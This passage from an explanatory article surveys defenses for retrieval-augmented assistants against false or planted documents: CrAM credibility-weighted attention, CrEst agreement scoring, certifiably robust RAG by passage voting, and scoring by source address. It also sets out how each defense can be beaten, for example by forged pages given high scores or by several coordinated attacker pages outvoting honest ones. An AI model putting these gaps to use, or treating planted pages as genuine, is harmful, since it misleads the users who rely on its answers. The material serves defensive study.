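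Telling the assistant to use its own knowledge wouldn't solve the problem either, because the assistant would rely less on both documents. It would correctly disregard the stranger's page but also disregard the real policy, which it should follow.

### Scoring the source

Methods that rate the reliability of each document more directly address models' failure to consider where text comes from. These methods require a score for each source and a way to make the model use it.

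*CrAM* (Deng et al., 2024) concentrates on the second step. The method first finds the attention heads that most affect whether a model repeats a false document. It then multiplies each of these heads' attention to a document by that document's credibility score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between two pages with scores of 1 and 0.1, the products are 0.5 and 0.05, and rescaling gives the reliable page 91% of the attention and the unreliable one 9%.

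When the context contained false documents, the method improved the answers of three open models by more than 20% without retraining them. But it can't correct the scores it receives, so if a forged page gets a high score, the multiplication gives that page more influence.

*CrEst* scores each document by how well it agrees with the others, on the assumption that reliable documents tend to agree. This made answers more accurate than the alternatives the researchers tried, and it doesn't require anyone to label websites by hand. However, it has the same weakness that the simulated attacks on search agents exploited. Three pages by the same attacker also agree with one another, and on a question that few other pages cover, they could easily be the largest group that does.

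In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang and colleagues (2024) accept that some passages will be false and try to limit the effect of each one. Their system has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage can't affect how the model reads a true one. If the answers are combined by a simple vote, k altered passages are guaranteed not to change the winner when it leads by more than 2k votes. For example, if seven of ten passages give 6 pm and three give 8 pm, an attacker who rewrites one passage can only narrow the count to six against four, but an attacker who rewrites two can force a tie.

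The guarantee depends on genuine pages agreeing, which they do more often about facts such as closing times than about what to buy. If seven honest reviews recommend five different supplements, no supplement gets more than three votes, and three planted pages can match or beat the most popular one. Reading pages separately also makes it harder to combine facts from several pages or notice that two have suspiciously similar wording.

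The scores could also draw on information that a page's author doesn't control. The software that fetches a page can pass its web address to the model separately from the page's text. A stranger who types "official site" on a page still can't make the software fetch it from the museum's address. For the shop, a developer could score the internal policy collection higher than anything from the web, which would correctly resolve the conflict between 30 and 60 days in both cases.

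A web address identifies the site but not necessarily the author. Experts and liars can both post on Reddit, and the criminals who planted false support numbers put some of them on university and government sites. For pages that many people can edit, a system would need to know who wrote the particular sentence and whether that person had a reason to lie.
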